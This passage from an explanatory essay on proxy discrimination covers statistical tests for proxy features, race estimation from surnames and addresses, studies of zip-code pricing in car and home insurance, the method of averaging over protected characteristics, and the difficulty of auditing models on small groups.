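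Choosing *T* is difficult because the same cut-off for every group, such as 95%, is far harder to reach for a small group. Let *B* be how many times more common a value is among the group's members than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with that value belongs to the group are *B* times the odds for the whole population. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the group makes up half the population, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so *B* has to be 19. If it makes up 3%, the starting odds are 3 to 97, so *B* has to be 19 × 97/3, or about 614.

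Sharma instead keeps *B* the same for every group and works out the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

| Group's share of the population | *B* needed to reach a fixed 95% | *T* when *B* is 19 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 99% |

Sharma first tried the test on artificial data with 10,000 records and a group that made up 20% of them. In one feature, the group's share rose steadily with the feature's value. In another, the group was concentrated in a single band near the middle. The third was a yes-or-no feature true of only 1% of people. When the most revealing part of each feature had a *B* of 40, the test estimated the group's share there at 89%, 86% and 85%, all above the 83% threshold. The AUC was 0.94 for the steadily rising feature but only 0.52 and 0.51 for the others,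 hardly better than guessing. When *B* was exactly 19, the estimated shares averaged 81%, 78% and 74%, so the test would often miss features that only just qualify.

On the Adult dataset, a standard file of US census records, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also identified nine countries of birth as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander, a group that made up 3.1% of the records. A fixed 95% cut-off would have identified only three of the nine. Mutual information, a common measure of average association, ranked birth in the United States above all nine, even though people born there were less likely than average to belong to the group.

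The auditor's choice of *B* can determine whether a feature counts as a proxy. In Californian census data, Sharma found that low educational attainment was a proxy for belonging to "some other race", a category with 11.7% of the people. Members made up at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just over the 28% threshold for a *B* of 3. With a *B* of 19, as in the other experiments, the threshold would have been about 72%. Sharma suggests that lenders could guide their choice by calculating how revealing already accepted features, such as credit scores, are. This is practical, but it judges new features by existing custom.

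The test examines one feature at a time, a limitation Sharma acknowledges. In the two-zip-code example, group A makes up 80% of the people in N, so *B* is 4 and zip code passes at a threshold of 19, even though it restores 36% of the gap between the groups. Each weak shopping feature has a *B* of only 1.5 and would pass even at a threshold of 3, but a hundred of them together restore 81% of the gap. Sharma leaves such combinations to checks for disparate impact.

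The test also doesn't depend on the model or its target. A lender can therefore screen thousands of features before building a model, but a flagged feature may turn out to have no effect on anyone's loan. A lender could reasonably use the test to list suspect features, then measure how each one affects the predictions. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. A lender stands to benefit from a test that clears most features individually, so an independent trial on real loan files would help.

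### When nobody recorded race

Each of these tests needs to know who belongs to which group, and most lenders have no record of their applicants' race. They usually estimate it from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Census tables show what share of people with a given surname belong to each group, and what share of each group lives in each neighbourhood. The method combines them:

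$$P(\text{group}\mid\text{surname, address}) \propto P(\text{group}\mid\text{surname}) \times P(\text{address}\mid\text{group}).$$

The symbol ∝ means that one multiplies the two numbers for each group, then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 70% to group B. Because 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in N, an address there multiplies the odds of belonging to group A by four, which raises the probability from 30% to about 63%. An address in S lowers it to about 10%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live. A newer version also uses first names.

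These probabilities blur the differences that auditors are looking for. Sharma gives an example in which the estimates average 0.9 for true members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. If the group really makes up 95% of the people with some value of a feature, the estimated share is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86,$$

so the feature would slip under a 95% threshold. Sharma's remedy is to put the threshold through the same formula, which lowers it to 0.86 as well. To do this, the lender has to know the two averages, and can measure them only on a sample of people whose race it knows.

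The same blurring affects comparisons between groups. If each borrower counts towards both groups in proportion to the estimated probabilities, then with those averages and two groups of equal size, a true gap of 10 points in default rates would look like a gap of 8. This assumes that errors in the probabilities are unrelated to default, which is doubtful. A Black borrower in a mostly White suburb will often get a low probability of being Black, and may also be better off than most Black borrowers. The estimated gap could then be too large or too small, and a larger sample would not correct it.

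Sharma's correction also fails when the suspect feature is zip code, because the estimates of race depend on the address. Suppose a lender estimates race from address alone, and its applicants from N are half group A and half group B. The estimates will still put group A's share at 80%, its share of N's residents in the census. The lender would therefore be testing the census figures rather than data about its own applicants. To test zip code properly, it would have to ask at least a sample of its applicants for their race.

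## What has the use of zip codes done in practice?

A zip code can reveal an American's race because many American cities remain segregated, partly because of government policy. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, mapped more than 200 cities, graded each neighbourhood for lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red. Its assessors treated Black residents as a reason to lower an area's grade. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, refused to back most loans in Black neighbourhoods. Economists disagree about how much effect the maps themselves had, since most of the red areas were already poor, but lenders and insurers kept avoiding such areas for decades. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in housing in 1968, but Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026) recount in *Redlined* that the insurer Nationwide later agreed to a $17.5 million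 settlement over claims that it had labelled Black zip codes undesirable.

Most of the field evidence on location comes from car insurance. Insurers multiply a base price by a factor for each thing they consider, such as the driver's age, past accidents and address. *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), by the algorithm auditing firm ORCAA, reports how much the location factor can vary within Illinois. In Harvey, where 94% of residents are not White, the average factor for injury cover is 2.57 times the one in Warsaw, where 6% are not White. The Illinois Secretary of State, who wants to ban pricing by zip code, supplied the data. The comparison uses two places near the extremes and does not account for claims costs, so it cannot show whether Harvey's prices are too high.

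### Four states in 2017

Insurers usually say that prices are higher in minority neighbourhoods because claims there cost more. In 2017 ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports tested this explanation. They asked every state for claims data by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any.

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* calculated the average loss in each zip code by dividing what all insurers had paid on liability claims there by the number of insured cars. Liability cover pays for injuries and damage that a driver causes to other people. The reporters then collected liability quotes for one imaginary customer, the schoolteacher whose Illinois quotes Huang and Hooker later reanalysed. For each insurer, they fitted one curve relating price to average losses in minority zip codes and another for the remaining zip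 codes, and compared the two curves where losses were high.

| State | Insurers charging over 10% more in minority zip codes with similar losses | Where the gaps appeared |
|---|---:|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 | At every level of risk |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 | In the riskiest zip codes |
| Texas | 9 of 18 | In the riskiest zip codes |
| California | 8 of 21 | In the riskiest zip codes |

These counts include subsidiaries that share a parent company and often a price list. The eight in California belong to three groups. California's "minority" zip codes also had to have below-median incomes and many uninsured drivers, so the result there does not separate the effect of race from the effects of those two factors.

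ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago neighborhoods, East Garfield Park, which is mostly non-White, and Lake View, which is largely White. Insurers had paid out about $172 a year per car in East Garfield Park and $216 in Lake View. Yet Geico Casualty quoted the same safe driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View. Since 1972, Illinois law has required each insurer to charge a single price for injury cover throughout Chicago, so the whole $71 difference must come from cover for property damage. Only eight of the 34 insurers had gaps above 10% within the city, probably in part because of the single price for injury cover.

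### What the insurers said

One insurer, USAA, attributed higher prices to congestion and car theft. Theft cannot explain these gaps, because liability cover does not pay for stolen cars. Congestion does cause crashes, but the loss figures already include the cost of those crashes. Congestion was also the reason Travelers gave in 1940 for refusing to insure Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, whose "congested area" was Harlem.

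California's insurance department raised a better objection, that the loss data were averages across insurers. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a Californian filing. The gap for a Nationwide subsidiary was 21% using Nationwide's losses and 14% using the state's averages. But the two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.43, so the state's averages are a rough guide to what any one insurer pays.

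Random errors in a measure of risk can make a real difference in risk look like a racial gap, but they mostly cancel out in averages over many zip codes. Huang and Hooker report that in Illinois the average quote was 35.5% higher in mostly non-White zip codes, while average losses were only 11.6% higher. Measurement error could explain a difference of that size only if it were systematic.

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, proposed an explanation for ProPublica's findings in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). The study compared the losses of all drivers in a zip code with the price for one driver. Suppose that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year costs an insurer $200 and someone who drives 5,000 miles costs $100, wherever they live. If everyone in a White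 zip code drives 10,000 miles and everyone in a minority zip code drives 5,000, average losses are $200 in the White zip code and $100 in the minority one. An insurer that charges a 10,000-mile driver $200 in both places treats that driver equally, but the price is twice the average loss in the minority zip code.

The journalists replied, in a response published by Carrier Management (2017), that they had compared areas with similar losses and found the same pattern for more than 40 types of driver. That does not remove the problem. If two areas have equal losses per car but people in one drive half as far, losses per mile there are twice as high. Someone who would drive the same distance in either area is then a bigger risk in that one, whatever their age or car.

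Nobody knows whether this error exaggerates or understates the gap in the real data. It exaggerates the gap if people in minority zip codes drive less. But if they have more accidents on their records, the area's average overstates the risk of a schoolteacher who has none, and the true gap is larger than the one ProPublica found. Records of individual policies and claims would settle the question, but insurers do not publish them.

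### Michigan bans the zip code

In 2019 Michigan barred car insurers from setting prices by "postal zone" but let them group drivers by "territory". The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024), written with the Detroit newsroom Outlier Media, draws on more than 52,000 pages of filings from the state's seven largest insurers. The reporters isolated the part of each price that depends on location and used it to rank each insurer's areas. They could match five insurers' maps to census data.

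| Insurer | Areas used after the ban | Black residents living in the dearest fifth of areas | White residents living there |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Auto Club | Census tracts | 58% | 7% |
| Citizens | Census block groups | 57% | 7% |
| State Farm | About 176,000 grid squares | 62% | Under 10% |
| Allstate | About 78,000 grid squares | 69% | 28% |
| Liberty Mutual | 83 counties | 76% | 41% |

The most expensive fifth of areas can contain far more than a fifth of the people. Half the state's population lives in Liberty Mutual's most expensive fifth.

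Michigan's ban on using zip codes to price car insurance changed insurers' maps more than their prices. Allstate used its old zip code rates to set rates for the squares on its new map, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024). Of the squares where the price jumped by at least 10% from a neighbouring square, 84% lay along a zip code boundary. Liberty Mutual switched from zip codes to whole counties, which are much larger. At both companies, the share of Black residents living in the most expensive areas rose by two points after the ban. The share of White residents living in those areas rose more, from 19% to 28% at Allstate and from 26% to 41% at Liberty Mutual, so the racial gap narrowed only because more White residents were in expensive areas.

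The Markup did not control for claims costs, and both the state regulator and several insurers said this made its analysis unreliable. Readers had asked whether crime explained the results, so the reporters repeated the analysis without coverage for theft and break-ins. The average share of Black residents in the most expensive fifth went from 64% to 65%. Three insurers and the regulator had also pointed to population density, so the reporters looked separately at each insurer's most densely populated areas. In Auto Club's densest areas, over 70% of Black residents lived in the most expensive parts, compared with about 25% of White residents.

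Crowding alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. But two equally crowded areas can differ in crashes, repair bills and lawsuits, and only claims data would show those differences. The filings didn't mention the racial makeup of any area.

### A city without location pricing

Washington, D.C. bars car insurers from pricing by location, and its insurance department (DISB) can require them to hand over claims data. The department's inquiry, *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, covered policies from 2019 to 2021 with one driver and one car. Analysts estimated each driver's race from name and address. Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year, compared with $705 for White drivers. Age, driving record, level of coverage and the other factors the department considered legitimate accounted for only about $55 of the $326 gap.

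The claims data support the opposite conclusion. Among the policies for which the analysts could link premiums to claims, Black drivers paid 1.39 times as much as White drivers, but insurers paid out 2.4 times as much on their claims. Black drivers were therefore paying too little relative to their claims, even though they were paying too much relative to their driving records. Credit scores produce the same kind of conflict.

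The department suspects that credit-based insurance scores and discounts for homeowners explain much of the remaining gap, but it did not collect data on either. The analysts also used addresses to estimate race, so the drivers they classified as Black come disproportionately from Black neighbourhoods. If crashes are more frequent or more expensive in those neighbourhoods and insurers cannot charge for it, residents' premiums will look low relative to their claims, and part of the result will reflect place rather than race. Either way, Black drivers still paid nearly 50% more than White drivers under a complete ban on location pricing.

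### The newest evidence, on homes

The most recent national study, *Redlined*, published by the Consumer Federation of America in July 2026, is about home insurance. Cornelissen and colleagues bought quotes for the same imaginary house in 32,978 zip codes. The average quote was 16% higher where Black households were the largest group than where White households were, and 30% higher where Hispanic households were. These gaps shrank to 10% and 11%, respectively, after the researchers controlled for the state, environmental risk, the age and density of housing, and the number and cost of claims.

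This study controls for claims, but Lynch's objection applies to it too. The imaginary house would cost $350,000 to rebuild in every zip code, whereas the claims come from the actual houses there. Claims tend to be smaller where houses are cheaper, so those areas can look safer than they would be for a $350,000 house. If houses in Black and Hispanic areas are cheaper on average, some of the remaining gap may come from this mismatch.

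The direction of the gap also varies by state. Before any adjustment for local risk, quotes in Black zip codes were 74% higher than in White ones in Michigan but 32% lower in North Carolina.

### Postcodes in Britain

The consumer charity Citizens Advice sent 649 test enquiries to British car insurers, using six invented customers and eight postcodes while keeping the car, job and claims history largely the same. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where most residents came from ethnic minorities, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'*. Changing the customer's name made no significant difference. Among 18,000 of the charity's debt clients, people of colour reported paying £250 more on average than White clients, according to Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market*.

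Citizens Advice concluded that crime, deprivation and road accidents did not explain the difference between areas, but eight postcodes are too few to separate so many influences. Poverty alone could produce a gap of similar size. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) puts the extra cost of car insurance for low-income households at over £300 a year.

Direct Line responded, in Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, that two people of different ethnicities with the same postcode and risk profile would pay the same price. That fits what happened when the charity changed the names, but it doesn't address the complaint about the postcode.

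The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), then obtained much better data for *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. It collected records of individual policies from insurers, including each policyholder's postcode, and related prices to the ethnic makeup of the area. Croucher (2025) reports in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* that people in some areas with larger minority populations may pay more, but that in most cases the reason is higher claims costs. This is the strongest evidence so far for the insurers' side, but it covers only England and Wales, and claims costs do not explain the price in some areas.

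### Amazon's delivery map

Decisions based on location can produce a racial pattern even when nobody predicts anything about individuals. In April 2016, the Bloomberg journalists David Ingold and Spencer Soper mapped the zip codes where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to its Prime subscribers. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as White residents to live in an area with the service. In Boston, the service covered the neighbourhoods surrounding Roxbury, which is largely Black, but not Roxbury itself.

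Amazon said that race had played no part and that it had chosen zip codes that had many Prime members and were close enough to its warehouses. That is a plausible way to plan delivery routes, but it meant that a Prime member in Roxbury paid the same fee as one in the next neighbourhood for slower delivery. Within weeks of the report, Amazon said it would extend same-day delivery to Roxbury, the Bronx and Chicago's South Side.

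### Is the zip code standing in for race?

Amazon's rule led to unequal service, but it almost certainly did not use zip codes as a proxy for race in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. The company could count its members in each zip code directly, and data on residents' race would not have made that count more accurate.

The insurance studies mostly show that people pay more in areas where more residents belong to a minority. It is much harder to show that location helps to predict claims only because it stands in for race. An analyst would have to check whether location predicts claims less well once race is known, which requires data on individual policyholders' claims, locations and race. ProPublica and Cornelissen and colleagues had only average claims, and The Markup had no claims data. The D.C. inquiry had claims and estimates of race, but no location pricing to examine. The FCA had individual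 policies but related them to the ethnicity of the area, so it could not separate a policyholder's own ethnicity from the neighbours'.

Huang and Hooker's test on the Illinois quotes does not fill this gap, because prices can differ from expected claims for reasons unrelated to risk or race. Some insurers, for example, charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around. ProPublica reported that Allstate had disclosed using this method in at least 24 states, and that nobody had studied its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

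The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* describes Colorado's plan to compare insurers' models with and without race. Regulators could use the comparison to learn which remedy might work. If insurance is expensive in an area because crashes and repairs there cost more, removing the influence of race from the model will leave the price high. Drivers there would pay less only if claims became cheaper, or if the insurer spread the cost of claims over a larger area and charged people elsewhere more.

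## Can using the protected characteristic make a model fairer?

A lender that leaves race out of its model lets zip code pick up part of the difference in default rates between racial groups. The lender can prevent this by including race when fitting the model, then averaging over race when scoring applicants.

Let *x* stand for an applicant's features and *a* for a group. The builders first train a model on both, which gives E[*Y* | *x*, *a*], the expected outcome for people in that group with those features. For each new applicant they calculate one prediction per group, as if the applicant belonged to it, and average the results:

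$$h(x) = \sum_a P(a)\,E[Y \mid x, a].$$

The weight *P*(*a*) is the group's share of all borrowers. The calculation does not use the applicant's own group, so two people with the same features get the same score.

A blind prediction also averages over the groups, but it weights them by their shares among people with the same features. In the example with two zip codes, it therefore predicted 18% for N and 12% for S. The new formula always weights each group at 50%. If the zip code has no effect of its own, the prediction for both N and S is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%.

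Now suppose again that living in N adds 2 points to anyone's risk.

| Model | Prediction in N | Prediction in S | Gap between the groups' average predictions | Average squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses group and zip code | A 22%, B 12% | A 20%, B 10% | 11.2 points | 0.1312 |
| Blind | 20% | 12% | 4.8 points | 0.1328 |
| Averaged | 17% | 15% | 1.2 points | 0.1337 |
| No zip code or group | 16% | 16% | 0 | 0.1344 |

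The averaged predictions for N and S differ by 2 points, which is the real effect of living in N. They no longer include the 6 points that came from who lives there, which leaves a gap of 1.2 points between the groups.

Compared with the blind model, everyone in N gains 3 points, including the 200 members of group B who live there. Everyone in S loses 3 points, including 200 members of group A. Overall, averaging helps the group with the higher recorded risk, which is not always the disadvantaged one. In the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, women were safer borrowers than the blind model predicted. Averaging would remove any reduction in predicted risk that the model had given them through features correlated with sex.

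### What it costs in accuracy

In a linear model, averaging amounts to fitting a coefficient β for group membership *s* and then entering the average of *s* for everybody. The blind prediction equals the averaged one plus β(*ŝ* − *s̄*), where *ŝ* is again the least-squares prediction of group membership and *s̄* is the average of *s*. Since the blind prediction is the best linear one that those features allow, the averaged one has a higher average squared error, by

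$$\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}).$$

In the example this is 0.1² × 0.09, or 0.0009, an increase of about 0.7%. The increase is small when the groups differ little in risk or the features are weak predictors of group membership, and then there is also little proxying to remove.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed the method and illustrated it with employment profiling data. They say that it maintains accuracy relative to restricting contentious variables outright. A blind model that keeps those variables is harder to match. In the table, averaging does better than dropping the zip code but worse than the blind model.

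Averaging also exposes the lender to competition. It prices loans in N for a 17% default rate when the actual rate is 20%, and covers the difference by overcharging people in S. A competitor with a blind model could offer people in S cheaper loans, leaving the first lender with the underpriced loans in N. Averaging is therefore easier to sustain when every lender has to do it.

### Smokers and women

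*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) works out the method for insurance. It describes Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same, but adds a justification from probability theory and a way to make the prices cover total costs. In its first example, women make up 85% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers in an invented health insurer's records. The table shows claims per person per year.

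| | Women | Men | Blind estimate | Averaged estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The blind insurer charges smokers 30% more than non-smokers, mostly because most smokers are women and women claim more. Averaging lowers the surcharge to about 9%. Women account for 53.6% of the claims but pay 47.8% of total premiums under blind prices and 45.7% under averaged prices.

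The averaged prices bring in enough for only 110.77 claims, when there were 112, because smoking adds more to women's claims than to men's. The insurer can close the shortfall by raising all its prices by about 1%, or by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average instead of their actual share of 44.8%. Either way, the price still does not depend on a customer's sex.

Lindholm and colleagues then simulated 100,000 health policies and trained neural networks on them. Smokers paid more for the costs of childbirth under the blind networks, because 80% of the simulated smokers were women. Averaging corrected this and left a shortfall of only 0.2%. If 80% of smokers were men, the blind price would understate the cost of smoking because it would also reflect men's lower risk, and averaging would raise smokers' prices. The simulation confirms how the method works, but not how much accuracy a real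 insurer would lose.

Even a fair estimate of costs may not lead to a fair price. Huang and Hooker cite research in which customers' responses and insurers' efforts to maximise profit undid fairness constraints imposed on the cost model.

### A test on New York defendants

The largest test of the method on real records is Yang and Dobbie's *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), which used 264,379 cases of Black and White men whom New York City courts released before trial between 2008 and 2013. The outcome was whether the defendant failed to appear in court, which 16% of Black and 10% of White defendants did. Black defendants were still 3.5 percentage points more likely to fail to appear when age, charges, criminal record and county income were held constant.

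Leaving race out changed the other coefficients, as the omitted-variable formula predicts. A drink-driving charge, more common among White defendants, lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points in the model without race and 6.4 points in the model with it. Yang and Dobbie conclude that averaging would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

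Their published coefficients suggest a more modest effect on the scores themselves. Given each group's average features, averaging would narrow the gap between the mean predictions for Black and White defendants from roughly 2.5 points under the blind model to about 2.1. A change that small could still alter many decisions if many defendants have scores near the threshold. The loss of accuracy would be tiny, about 0.02 percentage points off the 4.3% of variation in missed court dates that the blind model explains. All these figures rest on defendants whom judges released, so they may not hold for those kept in jail.

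Yang and Dobbie also tried training a model on White defendants alone and applying it to everyone. In that model, being ten years older lowers the predicted risk by 1.2 points instead of 2.6, so the choice of method matters. In the zip-code example, a model trained only on group B would predict 12% in N and 10% in S. This keeps the real 2-point difference between N and S, but the average predicted default rate is 11% when the true rate is 16%, so a lender would have to raise all the predictions before setting prices.

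### Deleting or altering the feature

Deleting a suspect feature requires no data on race and is easy for outsiders to check. In the example, it helps people in N even more than averaging does, but leaves people in S worse off. A lender or court that wanted to delete every feature linked to race might have none left. In the New York data, every feature Yang and Dobbie tested was correlated with race. All eight of the common criminal justice algorithms they reviewed excluded race but used criminal history.

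Sharma proposes altering the feature instead. A second model, the adjuster, uses a person's other features to calculate a correction, which the lender adds to the suspect feature. The adjuster is trained to reduce the group's share of people at the feature's most revealing values, with a penalty for large corrections. The lender needs to know people's groups during training but not when it scores them.

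The main test on real data used the Californian census records in which low educational attainment was a proxy for "some other race". The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Deleting the education variable reduced the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows the results of three strengths of adjustment by a neural network.

| Version of the education feature | Group's share in the most revealing band (lower estimate) | Share of education's contribution to the AUC that remained |
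|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 29% | 100% |
| Light adjustment | 24% | 89% |
| Medium adjustment | 16% | 77% |
| Heavy adjustment | 14% | 51% |

The heavy adjustment brought the share close to the group's 11.7% of the population, so education by itself revealed very little about who belonged to it. Adding random noise worked far worse. By the time the noise had reduced the share to 20%, education no longer improved the predictions at all. Still, education added only about 0.01 to the AUC before either change, so many lenders might prefer to delete it and avoid the extra model.

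A deeper problem is that the adjuster's correction depends only on the other features, which the lender's own model also uses. A flexible enough model could therefore learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature. Some of the accuracy that remains after the adjustment may come from this. The adjuster also works on one feature at a time, which is the main limit of Sharma's test. The main experiments measure how revealing the feature is and how accurate the model is, but not whether members of the group get better or worse predictions.

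### A gap that averaging leaves alone

The most common objection to averaging is that it doesn't remove differences in features between the groups. In the version of the example where savings fully explain default, 25% of people without savings default, compared with 5% of people with savings. A model that includes savings already gives people with the same savings the same prediction in either group, so averaging changes nothing. The 10-point gap between the groups remains because three quarters of group A have no savings, compared with one quarter of group B.

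Lindholm and colleagues accept this, and note that their formula does not try to correct historical injustice. It would work the same way if the labels "woman" and "man" were swapped. A defender can add that gaps due to savings and gaps due to proxying need different remedies, so it helps to know how much of each there is. That reply is weaker when the feature is itself a product of unequal treatment. If police arrest Black men more often for the same behaviour, averaging stops the model from using an arrest record as a proxy for race, but the model still counts the extra arrests.

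A lender that wants to close the remaining gap in approval rates can set a separate threshold for each group. With a single threshold of 15%, it approves the 250 savers in group A and the 750 in group B, and 50 of these 1,000 borrowers default. It could close the gap in two ways, in each case choosing at random among people with equal scores.

- **Approve half of each group.** The lender accepts 250 people without savings in group A and turns away 250 savers in group B. It still makes 1,000 loans, but defaults double to 100.
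- **Approve three quarters of each group.** Nobody in group B loses a loan. Another 375 people in group A get loans and repay them, but 125 more default, which costs the lender money and may leave those borrowers worse off than a refusal would have.

Separate thresholds can equalise error rates instead of approval rates. The racial weights that Babii and colleagues applied to jail decisions work this way. In either case, the decision-maker has to know each person's group when making the decision, and two people who differ only in group can get different answers. Averaging needs group membership only for training, and it gives those two people the same answer.

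### Getting the data

Lenders and insurers that have never recorded race or religion would have to collect that data before they could use averaging, a requirement that Lindholm and colleagues stress. They expect customers to find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive when the answers seem irrelevant to the policy, and some may lie. Prince and Schwarcz would make collecting and disclosing such data compulsory in some cases, so a company would not have to explain why it was asking when its competitors were not.

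Answers from a representative sample of customers can be enough to estimate the model, since the final price ignores each customer's own group. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the approach to characteristics that the insurer sees only in a privacy-protected form. In one simple version, customers give a false answer with a known probability, such as 25%. The insurer cannot be sure of any one customer's group, but it can correct for the false answers across thousands of customers.

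More data may not help if some combinations of feature and group do not exist. To price a policy for someone from a girls' college, the formula needs an estimate of what a man from the same college would cost. Lindholm and colleagues suggest dropping such a feature or assuming that sex has the same effect whatever the college, which nobody can check. The same problem arises in a zip code where everyone belongs to one racial group, so averaging is least reliable where zip code best predicts race. More combinations are missing if an insurer has to average over sex, race and disability together. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another method, designed to handle several protected characteristics.

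### Is it disparate treatment?

Builders who use race to remove its influence may still face a claim of disparate treatment. *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes the worry that courts will see such corrections as intentional discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that race is used only to estimate the model, and that the finished model gives Black and White defendants with the same record the same score. They find the race-blind model harder to defend, because it lets race affect scores through other features. Their defence does not cover separate thresholds for each race, which treat people differently by race when the decision is made.

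They wrote before the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* quotes the court's warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". An opponent of averaging could cite that sentence against any use of race in training, while a supporter could cite it against a model that excludes race but uses zip code as a proxy for it.

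## How can a high score hide failure on a small group?

A hospital or lender that knows everyone's race, sex and age can still overlook a model's failures if it reports only a single overall score. Two kinds of imbalance make this likely. Class imbalance means one outcome is much rarer than the other, as when few patients have a disease. Group imbalance means one group of people is much smaller than another. When both occur, people in the smaller group who have the rarer outcome make up a small fraction of a small fraction of the data.

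Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 10% of whom belong to a minority group. In each group, 1% of people have a disease, so there are 90 cases in the majority and 10 in the minority. The table compares four models that raise no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of healthy people the model correctly clears.

| Majority cases found (of 90) | Minority cases found (of 10) | Accuracy | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
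|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 99.00% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 81 | 0 | 99.81% | 81% | 90.5% |
| 81 | 8 | 99.89% | 89% | 94.5% |
| 73 | 8 | 99.81% | 81% | 90.5% |

The model in the first row never predicts disease, yet it is 99% accurate. Its balanced accuracy of 50% reveals this failure. But a model that misses all 10 cases in the minority group still has a balanced accuracy of about 90%. Finding 8 of those cases would raise its accuracy by only 0.08 points. The model in the last row does about equally well in both groups, but none of the three overall scores distinguishes it from the model that misses every case in the minority group.

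The AUC has the same weakness. If a model ranked every sick person in the majority above every healthy person, but ranked the minority's sick people at random, its AUC would still be 0.95, because nine in ten sick people belong to the majority. Recall, balanced accuracy and the AUC all correct for the rarity of the disease, but they average over all sick people, so poor results in the minority have little effect on the score.

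### Ten cases are too few

Calculating recall separately for each group shows when a model fails completely on one of them. If the model finds none of the minority's 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval (the usual range of plausible values) for its true recall on that group is 0% to 31%. If it finds 81 of the majority's 90 cases, the interval is 82% to 95%.

Smaller failures are much harder to detect. A recall of 8 out of 10 has a confidence interval of roughly 44% to 97%, so the model might work better for the minority than for the majority, or only half as well. A model that finds 60% of minority cases overall would still find at least 8 out of 10 in about one test in six.

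Actual test sets are often smaller still, because builders use most of their records for training. If the hospital keeps a fifth of its records for testing, it can expect two minority cases in the test set. Estimating a recall of about 80% to within 10 points either way takes about 60 cases. That means testing 6,000 members of the minority, or 60,000 people if the hospital samples at random. A small audit that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists.

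Statistical methods can produce somewhat more precise estimates from the same labelled data. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) audited a chest X-ray model with 500 images that radiologists had labelled and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Using the unlabelled images as well cut the variance of the estimated recall gap between men and women by 60.9%, about as much as increasing the number of labelled images to 1,280 would. But men and women each made up around half of the patients, and such a method has far less information to use when a group has only two labelled cases.

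### Groups defined by several traits

Each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups. Five traits produce 32 groups, so the hospital's 100 cases average about three per group. Ten traits produce 1,024 groups, most of which have no cases.

Auditors often leave out groups too small to measure reliably. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* did not compare races in an eye-disease dataset because fewer than 3.7% of the people in it were Black. Omitting the comparison is better than publishing a meaningless number, but it leaves no evidence of whether the model works for Black patients.

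Auditors who measure every group risk finding gaps that don't exist. Suppose a model has a recall of exactly 80% in each of 32 groups, and the auditor has ten positive cases from each. By chance alone, at least one group will almost always get a perfect score, and about two times in three another group will score 50% or less.

### What training does to a small group

Small groups also have less influence on the model itself. Suppose the disease raises a blood marker in the majority and lowers it in the minority, and the hospital uses a model with a single coefficient for the marker. A positive coefficient helps find the 90 majority cases but makes the 10 minority cases look healthy, while a negative one does the opposite. The positive coefficient gives the lower average loss, so the trained model uses it. The clinic that minimised absolute error left ten patients in a hundred without nurse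 visits for the same reason.

A more flexible model could learn both patterns if its features distinguished the two groups. But it would have only ten cases from which to learn the minority's pattern. Many training methods also penalise complexity, which makes a model less likely to learn a pattern that barely lowers the loss.

Some evidence from medicine fits this account. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models did best on the age and sex groups with the most images, and substantially worse on patients under 40 and over 65. The comparison does not isolate the effect of group size, because disease may also look different in young or old chests.

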